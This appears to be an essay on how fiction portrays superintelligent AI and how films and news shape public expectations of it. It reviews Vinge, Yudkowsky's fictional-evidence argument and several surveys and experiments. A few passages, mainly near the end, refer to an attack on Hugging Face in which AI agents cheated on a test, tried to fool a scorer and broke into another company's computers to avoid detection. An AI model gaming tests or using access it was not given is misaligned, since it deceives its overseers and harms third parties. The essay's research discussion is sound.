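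Vinge believed that the important story was the sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar. The science fiction editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they consider an intelligence greater than their own, and that the future will become just as hard to predict once such minds exist.

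People conclude from this that a character cannot be significantly smarter than its author. This rule resembles Vinge's principle, since an author who wrote down a genius's every thought would have had those thoughts. But Vinge's principle applies to someone who must predict without help and before the other agent acts, whereas an author can get help, take years, and decide what happens.

### Ways round the rule

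An author can spend months on a decision that a character has to make in ten seconds. An author who works on the scene for 200 hours has 72,000 times as long as the character. This lets authors portray characters who think much faster than they do, provided they can eventually find the character's answer themselves.

An author can choose the solution first and then create the problem. To have a heroine factor 8,633 in her head, he only needs to multiply 89 by 97 beforehand. Similarly, a crime writer can choose the murderer first and then add clues, such as mud on the murderer's boots.

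This method makes intelligence look more powerful than it is. Suppose a detective sees a tanned man with a limp and announces that he is a soldier back from a foreign war. If only one such man in five were a soldier, a real detective who reasoned this way would be wrong four times out of five. The fictional detective is right because the author has decided that the man is a soldier. Greater intelligence would not help the real detective much, because he lacks evidence.

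An author can ask an expert for knowledge he doesn't have. A novelist who barely knows the rules of Go could have his heroine play AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised professionals. But he couldn't explain why she chose it, and no expert can tell him what someone cleverer than every expert would think.

Finally, an author can show the results of a greater mind's thinking and leave out the reasoning. He can write that a machine cured a disease even if he doesn't know the cure himself. In Vinge's later novels, as SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes, an entity called the Blight destroys one civilisation after another. Readers can see from the destruction how powerful it is, even if they never learn how it plans. They are like the club player's brother, who could predict the result of a game without understanding the moves.

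The rule is therefore too strong. An author can write characters who are faster, better informed or more successful than he is, but he can't write out, step by step, reasoning that he could not have worked out himself or borrowed from someone else.

Readers also have to recognise that the character is clever. A character who always made the right decision might seem foolish, much as the students in Dunning's experiments underrated a perfect test paper. The author can have her explain her reasoning, but if readers can follow the whole explanation, the reasoning is not beyond them.

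In *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, katydee (2014) announced that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, had finished a series of posts on writing intelligent characters. His approach is to show intelligence in how a character looks at problems and solves them, so the author has to do the thinking too. A commenter reports, however, that when the novelist Wildbow saw the guide, he replied that he just does what feels natural.

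The advice should help an author write a character as clever as the author is on his best day, after long preparation. It doesn't answer Campbell's objection, which was about thoughts that no preparation would produce.

### What authors leave out

Fiction writers often avoid showing much greater minds at full strength. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, Tunç Blumenthal is the most advanced of the travellers, but he has lost most of the hardware that made him so capable. This let Vinge put him in scenes with less advanced people and leave his former abilities to the reader's imagination, though we don't know whether Vinge did it for that reason.

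In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a supercomputer stops helping people win wars because it considers war and violence illogical, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. Many human pacifists have reached the same conclusion, so Lem didn't need a greater mind to write this refusal, and the refusal alone can't convince a reader that the machine is more intelligent than a person.

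An older example is the legend that the medieval scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste owned a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories end with a mishap in which the head is destroyed, sometimes by a terrified layperson. The moral is that mortals should not have such power, but the ending also spares the storyteller from supplying many answers.

In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, according to SF Encyclopedia, the reader knows something throughout that the characters never discover, and at the end the surviving spacefarers choose the wrong direction. Vinge lets the reader see their mistake by keeping a fact from the characters, without having to make anyone more intelligent. An author can make one character look far cleverer than the rest in the same way, by letting only that character know something important.

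### Why a convincing character can still mislead

Even if an author created a machine whose every thought was convincing, the story could still be a poor forecast, because most plots need a contest that the hero can win. If a club chess player played a hundred games against an opponent rated 800 points above her, she would score about one point, perhaps by winning once. Such upsets do happen, but a film would probably be about that one game, and the audience wouldn't see the other ninety-nine.

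In 2002, Nick Bostrom asked his readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct, without warning and without a successor. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off monsters or robot warriors, but it would be less fun to watch.

A story also works better if the audience can share the characters' motives. The Royal Society's report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) gives the television series *Westworld* as an example. Human actors play its robots, who want to escape and discover themselves, so viewers identify with them easily. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots rebel and destroy their masters.

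Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge has another explanation for why imagined machines so often turn against people. She argues that machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that these qualities would also let them refuse to. This is plausible for a machine meant to be a friend, because we may want a friend's affection to be freely given. It is much less plausible for a machine that designs medicines, because a machine can outperform everyone at a task without being able to refuse it, as Stockfish does at chess.

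Film-makers also need a villain that the audience can see. The robots in the *Terminator* films have bodies and are plainly trying to kill the heroes. The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to film, because the attackers were programs with no bodies, and their goal of fooling a scorer that didn't exist would seem absurd in a villain.

### Arguing from films

Yudkowsky calls drawing conclusions about the real world from such stories the fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence. He first used that name in a talk in 2003, according to *Generalization from fictional evidence*. Yudkowsky (2007) made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he complained that people often responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

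He begins with the distortions that come from the need to entertain, but says that correcting for them isn't enough, because a story has no probabilities. His parody has a hero enter an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Unlike a forecaster, who can leave such questions open, a novelist has to choose one weapon and keep adding details. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them will is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

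His next argument is that most of the work of forecasting goes into finding which possibilities deserve attention. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, is so specific that it takes 100 bits to pick it out from all the alternatives:

no evidence: odds of about 1 to 2^100

98 bits of evidence: odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent

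100 bits: odds of 1 to 1, or 50 per cent

105 bits: odds of 32 to 1, or 97 per cent

Nobody has measured the figure of 100 bits, but the example shows why "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" is a bad question to start with. Someone who has only seen the film but treats the question as open is acting as though she already had about 98 bits of evidence.

A film can also determine which questions people ask. Someone who starts from a war between humans and robots will ask who would win, and may not ask what other kinds of artificial mind are possible or whether anyone could predict what a more intelligent one would do. Yudkowsky adds that people who commit the fallacy refer to a film as though it were a historical case from some other planet. They don't believe the films are prophecies. Fans of *The Terminator*, for example, did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war.

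Someone once cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel, as evidence that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer connections to increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the condition of a person who had never existed. The novel can be some evidence of what Vinge expected, though he may have had other reasons for writing Tunç that way. It isn't evidence of what such hardware would do.

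This argument seems right about using stories as evidence, but people can also use them to think of possibilities they would otherwise have missed. The Royal Society says that stories about AI bring alternative futures to people's attention and make it possible to debate them. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) write in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* that stories open up new possibilities but also distract.

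Yudkowsky's own arithmetic partly supports this reply. If finding the right possibility is most of the work, an author who puts a good one on the list has done something useful, even if he can't say how likely it is. But he would need a reason for choosing it besides entertainment value, and readers often can't tell whether he had one. Yudkowsky also thinks that relying on other people's imaginations does the most harm by stopping people from using their own. So a reader benefits most by working out what would have to be true for the story to happen, and then considering what else could happen if it were true.

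The Royal Society also reports that some participants in a workshop on earlier technologies thought fears about nuclear power had partly helped, by encouraging people in the field to build safety into their work. This is weak support for fiction, because much of that fear came from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and real accidents. Vinge's failed story is a better example of what writing fiction can teach, because he learned about the limits of prediction from being unable to write it. Readers could not have learned this from a plot in which everything worked out.

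### What the stories have in common

Stories can widen the range of futures people consider only if the stories differ from one another. The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge studied this in four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. They discussed fiction and non-fiction in the English-speaking West, particularly Britain.

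The report concludes that the best-known stories give AI a body, usually a human one, and are either extremely hopeful or extremely fearful, often depending on whether people stay in control. It names exceptions, such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which humanity depends on a machine that spans the world, and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent AI systems govern society. In Japan, the best-known intelligent machine is Doraemon, a chubby, friendly robot cat.

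The report does not claim to be a systematic review. The participants discussed works they knew, and famous films come to mind more easily than obscure novels, so the workshops can't show what share of all stories has these features. An analysis of a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles also found that control is a recurring motif in films about AI. But subtitles contain only what characters say, and films are unusually likely to resemble each other. The director Lana Wachowski has complained that studios discourage originality by deciding which films to make on the basis of earlier ones.

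In a 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal divided English-language Western stories about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, summarise them as follows:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: AI puts people out of work |
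| Gratification: AI helps satisfy people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: that power turns against them |

The pairs show how the same ability can produce both a hopeful and a frightening story, but the categories overlap. When Cave and colleagues described the categories for a survey, they mistakenly put the replacement of friendships under obsolescence instead of alienation. Sorting stories this way also doesn't show how common each kind is.

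Chubb and colleagues asked 25 scholars interested in the future of AI which stories about it dominate and which are missing. The scholars thought the dominant stories were either too optimistic or too threatening, and they wanted more about everyday uses such as gardening, cooking and caring for the elderly. Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied the scholars' beliefs about stories, not the stories themselves.

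The three projects largely agree, but they are not independent. Cave and Dihal were both on the team behind the Royal Society's report, and Chubb and colleagues built on their work. The projects' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had each sampled stories at random and reached the same conclusion.

Cave and Dihal's four fears don't include being unable to tell whether a machine is right. The closest is the fear of an uprising, since it involves machines more powerful than people, but the characters in such stories usually know that something has gone wrong. A user who accepts a fluent wrong answer doesn't know this, and on film she would look the same as a user who accepts a right one.

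## What films, fiction and news do to people's expectations

If a survey finds that fans of *The Terminator* are more worried than other people that machines will rebel, the film may have caused the worry, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to watch it. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to watch the film or not, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Pintér (2026) reviewed English-language research up to 2025 in the Hungarian paper *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* and found few such experiments and no studies of long-term effects.

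### What British people had heard and what they thought likely

Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the UK online and weighted the answers to match the population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI went on to read eight statements, one for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's scheme. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to come true. The table counts ratings of 8 to 10 as "likely" and 1 to 3 as "unlikely":

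| What AI might do | Had heard it | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace people | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 42% | 7% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| Let us live for ever | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% |
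| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% |

The third statement, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", is the one about greater minds. It concerned 45 per cent of people and excited 7 per cent, but only 20 to 23 per cent, depending on age, expected it to affect them in their lifetime. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought this statement and three others were likely to come true. This is inconsistent with their own figures, in which no more than 48 per cent gave any of the eight statements a high rating.

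The statement is also ambiguous. People who agreed may have been thinking of a robot army, a chess engine or the computers that run the banks. Cave and colleagues use the statement to represent the fear of an uprising, but it doesn't mention one. The answers show that many people expect computers to overtake them in some sense, but not what they think the computers would do next.

People tended to find the better-known ideas more likely. Across the eight statements, the correlation between the first two columns of figures is 0.82. The military statement is an exception, because more people thought it likely than had heard it. People may believe a story because they have heard it often, or a story may spread because people find it believable. A better test would compare, for each statement, people who had heard it with people who hadn't, though the two groups might also differ in other ways.

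When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. *The Terminator* was mentioned twice. The most common title was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions, perhaps because it contains the words people had to explain.

### Why science fiction fans support AI

According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67 per cent of Americans who often watched science fiction favoured developing AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because films often portray AI negatively.

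The 12-point gap in support for AI between frequent viewers and non-viewers doesn't show that the films made anyone more favourable, because an interest in technology could lead people both to watch the films and to support AI. Suppose that 80 per cent of technology enthusiasts and 50 per cent of other people support AI, whatever they watch. If 57 per cent of frequent viewers are enthusiasts and only 17 per cent of non-viewers are, support will be 67 per cent among frequent viewers and 55 per cent among non-viewers, even though the films have no effect. An interest in technology may well also explain why people in the same survey who used voice assistants such as Siri were 12 points more likely to support developing AI.

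In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed this survey more carefully. NORC, a research organisation, had interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. They then compared people who were alike in age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and several other respects.

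Science fiction viewers' advantage in support mostly disappeared. Support was 0.04 points higher for each step up a four-step viewing scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, which could easily be chance. Viewing also didn't predict how people's attitudes changed between the interviews. The estimated difference in change between the lightest and heaviest viewers was 0.06 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.12 to +0.24, so a large effect over those six months is unlikely.

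But this analysis could miss an effect of films. Brewer and colleagues also controlled for how often people followed technology news and talked about technology. If a film prompts someone to read about AI, and the reading makes her more favourable towards it, the change will appear as an effect of the news rather than the film. The analysis could also miss older influences, such as any effect *The Terminator* had on a forty-year-old woman who saw it at twelve, decades before the first interview.

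### What the news adds

People who followed technology news did become more favourable to AI. Over the six months, those who followed it nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in that direction than those who hardly followed it. Brewer and colleagues think this is because news about AI was mostly positive. Of the 114 stories they examined from that period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as dangerous or out of control. This explanation is plausible, though people who were already becoming keener on AI might also have chosen to read more about it.

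Although the news was optimistic about AI, more people mentioned dangers (13 per cent) than progress (9 per cent) when interviewers asked for the first thing that came to mind about it. Those who followed technology news more closely were more likely to mention each of these. Only 56 people, about 3 per cent, mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world.

Frequent science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to mention dangers, but they were more likely to name a film or a fictional machine. The count of dangers may understate their worries. Thirty-five people answered with *The Terminator* or Skynet, the film's computer system, which tries to wipe out humanity. Brewer and colleagues could put an answer in more than one category, but they counted only about 1 per cent of all answers as both fiction and danger, so some people who said "Terminator" were not counted as mentioning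 a danger.

Brewer and colleagues also found that the effect of science fiction seemed to depend on people's other habits. Among those who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers of science fiction had a predicted score of 2.89 at the second interview, and non-viewers 2.30. Among those who never followed such news, the scores were almost equal. Keen viewers who often talked about technology scored only 1.77, compared with 2.65 for keen viewers who never did. Perhaps the news makes friendly machines seem more realistic, while people who talk about technology dwell on the frightening ones. However, adding all such combinations to the analysis raised the share of differences it explained only from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent, so they matter very little overall.

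Other surveys have linked science fiction to more negative attitudes. Pintér describes one by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, who questioned 1,541 Americans in 2015. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after Liang and Lee controlled for factors such as age. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, people who consumed more science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more opposed than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

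Someone can want more research on AI and still be afraid of an armed robot, so these results are less contradictory than they look. The difference between the two audiences could come from the films' influence, but it could just as well come from choice, since people who distrust machines may prefer films that match their views.

### A film about a jewel thief and his robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues directly tested a film's influence. They randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films and analysed the answers of 56 of them. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and does not involve robots. The students answered questions straight after the film and again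 online about 16 days later.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of robots that help the elderly than the other students did. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale after the film and 0.97 two weeks later. But they were not reliably more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points at first, with an uncertainty range of about −0.3 to +0.7, and 0.12 points two weeks later. With so few students, the film could have made them noticeably more willing or somewhat less willing.

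Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film led to greater acceptance by an indirect route. It gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links gives the size of the indirect effect:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30 points

However, only the first link comes from the experiment, because only the film was randomly assigned. A student who had always liked robots might score high on clarity, fit with her values, and willingness, which would produce the second and third links even if none of the three affected the others. The students' overall willingness is better evidence of the film's effect, and it hardly changed.

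A clear idea of what robots can do can also be wrong. Appel and colleagues measured clarity with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". After watching a film about a robot looking after an old man, anyone could name some chores, but nobody checked whether real robots could do them. A film might therefore make people more confident about what a machine will do without making them better at predicting it.

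Appel and colleagues cite other experiments showing that people who have read a story use its claims, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. They still do this when the story has a fantastic setting, though to a lesser extent. Readers can't look up what a machine that doesn't exist yet would do, the way they can check a false claim about geography.

### Five minutes of video

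*Robot and Frank* is about an imaginary machine. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, studied people's beliefs about language models, which anyone can use. In November 2024, they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three informational videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The rest depended on the version:

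- The *machine* video explained how a model produces text.
- The *tool* video explained which tasks models are suitable for.
- The *companion* video presented models as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

The participants then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. Chen and colleagues found the same in a second study of 604 people nine months later. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about the models and how much they trusted them, but not which mental capacities they thought the models had. Chen and colleagues planned groups large enough to detect a medium difference, so they could have missed a small one.

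People who have just heard a narrator call language models companions may simply repeat that message in their ratings. The second study also tested behaviour by having participants look for factual information with the help of a model's answers. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This is encouraging because contradictions are one of the few signs of error that a person can spot in an answer on a subject she doesn't know.

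Two people could give a model the same high rating for having intentions, yet one might expect it to protect its users and the other might expect it to deceive them. Believing that a model gets tired implies a clearer prediction, that it will do worse after a long day.

Pictures and wording can also change how much people support AI, at least briefly. In an earlier experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, people read a text that presented AI as either progress or a danger, alongside images of either helpful robots or menacing machines such as Skynet. Support was highest when the hopeful text came with friendly images and lowest when the frightening text came with menacing ones.

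### What people can imagine and what they expect

People who can describe a robot uprising in detail may not expect one. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. The students first imagined a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately said what they thought would really happen.

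More than half of the students found the bad future easier to imagine than the good one. They described wars against robots and machine dictatorships. About a third of all the students at some point named a film and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Their good futures were vaguer and much closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *imagination gap* and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories about AI.

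Stories may well contribute to the gap, but the interviews can't show how much. Whatever the subject, disaster may be easier to describe than contentment because it has events to recount. Vicsek and Pinter could test this by asking similar students to describe the best and worst future of their city. If the gap was just as wide, films about robots would be a poor explanation for the one in the interviews.

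The students expected a much milder future than the ones they imagined. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was completely unrealistic. Most believed it exaggerated real problems. The students usually put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away, if they thought them possible at all, and found it more plausible that robots would make everyday life easier. A few had become more optimistic about AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

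The interviews also show a weakness in surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers. Fifty of the students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If jokes and conversation spread the same images to everyone, a survey might find no difference between people who watch science fiction and people who don't, even though the genre had influenced both groups.

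Using real AI systems seems to have changed some expectations. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of the students in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half in 2024–25. The first group often assumed AI would not be capable of real artistic creativity in the foreseeable future. This assumption had largely disappeared in the second group, and some worried that AI was already taking over artistic work. The later students also relied less on films and more on their own experience when they talked about the future. The two groups were made up of different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can easily picture machines conquering the world and still underestimate what machines will soon be able to do.

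### Asking what the machine would do

Most of this research measures whether people like, fear or support AI, which is a poor guide to how they think a more capable system would behave. Suppose two people score the same on a scale of fear of AI, but one expects robots with guns and the other expects a program to cheat on a test and break into another company to avoid getting caught. Only the second would have come close to predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

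Some studies come closer to the question. Vicsek and Pinter asked a small group of students what would happen, but couldn't compare them with people unfamiliar with the films. In a study that Pintér describes, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Afterwards, nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Pintér points out that we don't know what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have influenced their views.

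None of these studies compared people's predictions with what an AI system did, so they don't show whether films and news make people better or worse at predicting a more capable system.

Researchers could find out with an experiment much like Appel and colleagues'. They would randomly assign participants to watch a film about a robot rebellion, a film without any AI or a news report about a real incident. Everyone would then read about a test that an AI agent had taken and estimate how likely it was that the agent had given up, asked for help, cheated or attacked someone else's computers. The researchers could score these forecasts against what the agent had actually done. They would need to include plenty of tests in which nothing unusual happened, because otherwise the participants who expected the worst would look like the best forecasters.

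The same experiment could test Vicsek and Pinter's suggestion that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns sound like film plots. Half the participants could read that an agent "escaped", and the other half that it "used a network connection it was not supposed to have". If the first group thought further trouble was less likely, the resemblance to fiction would have made them less cautious about the same event.
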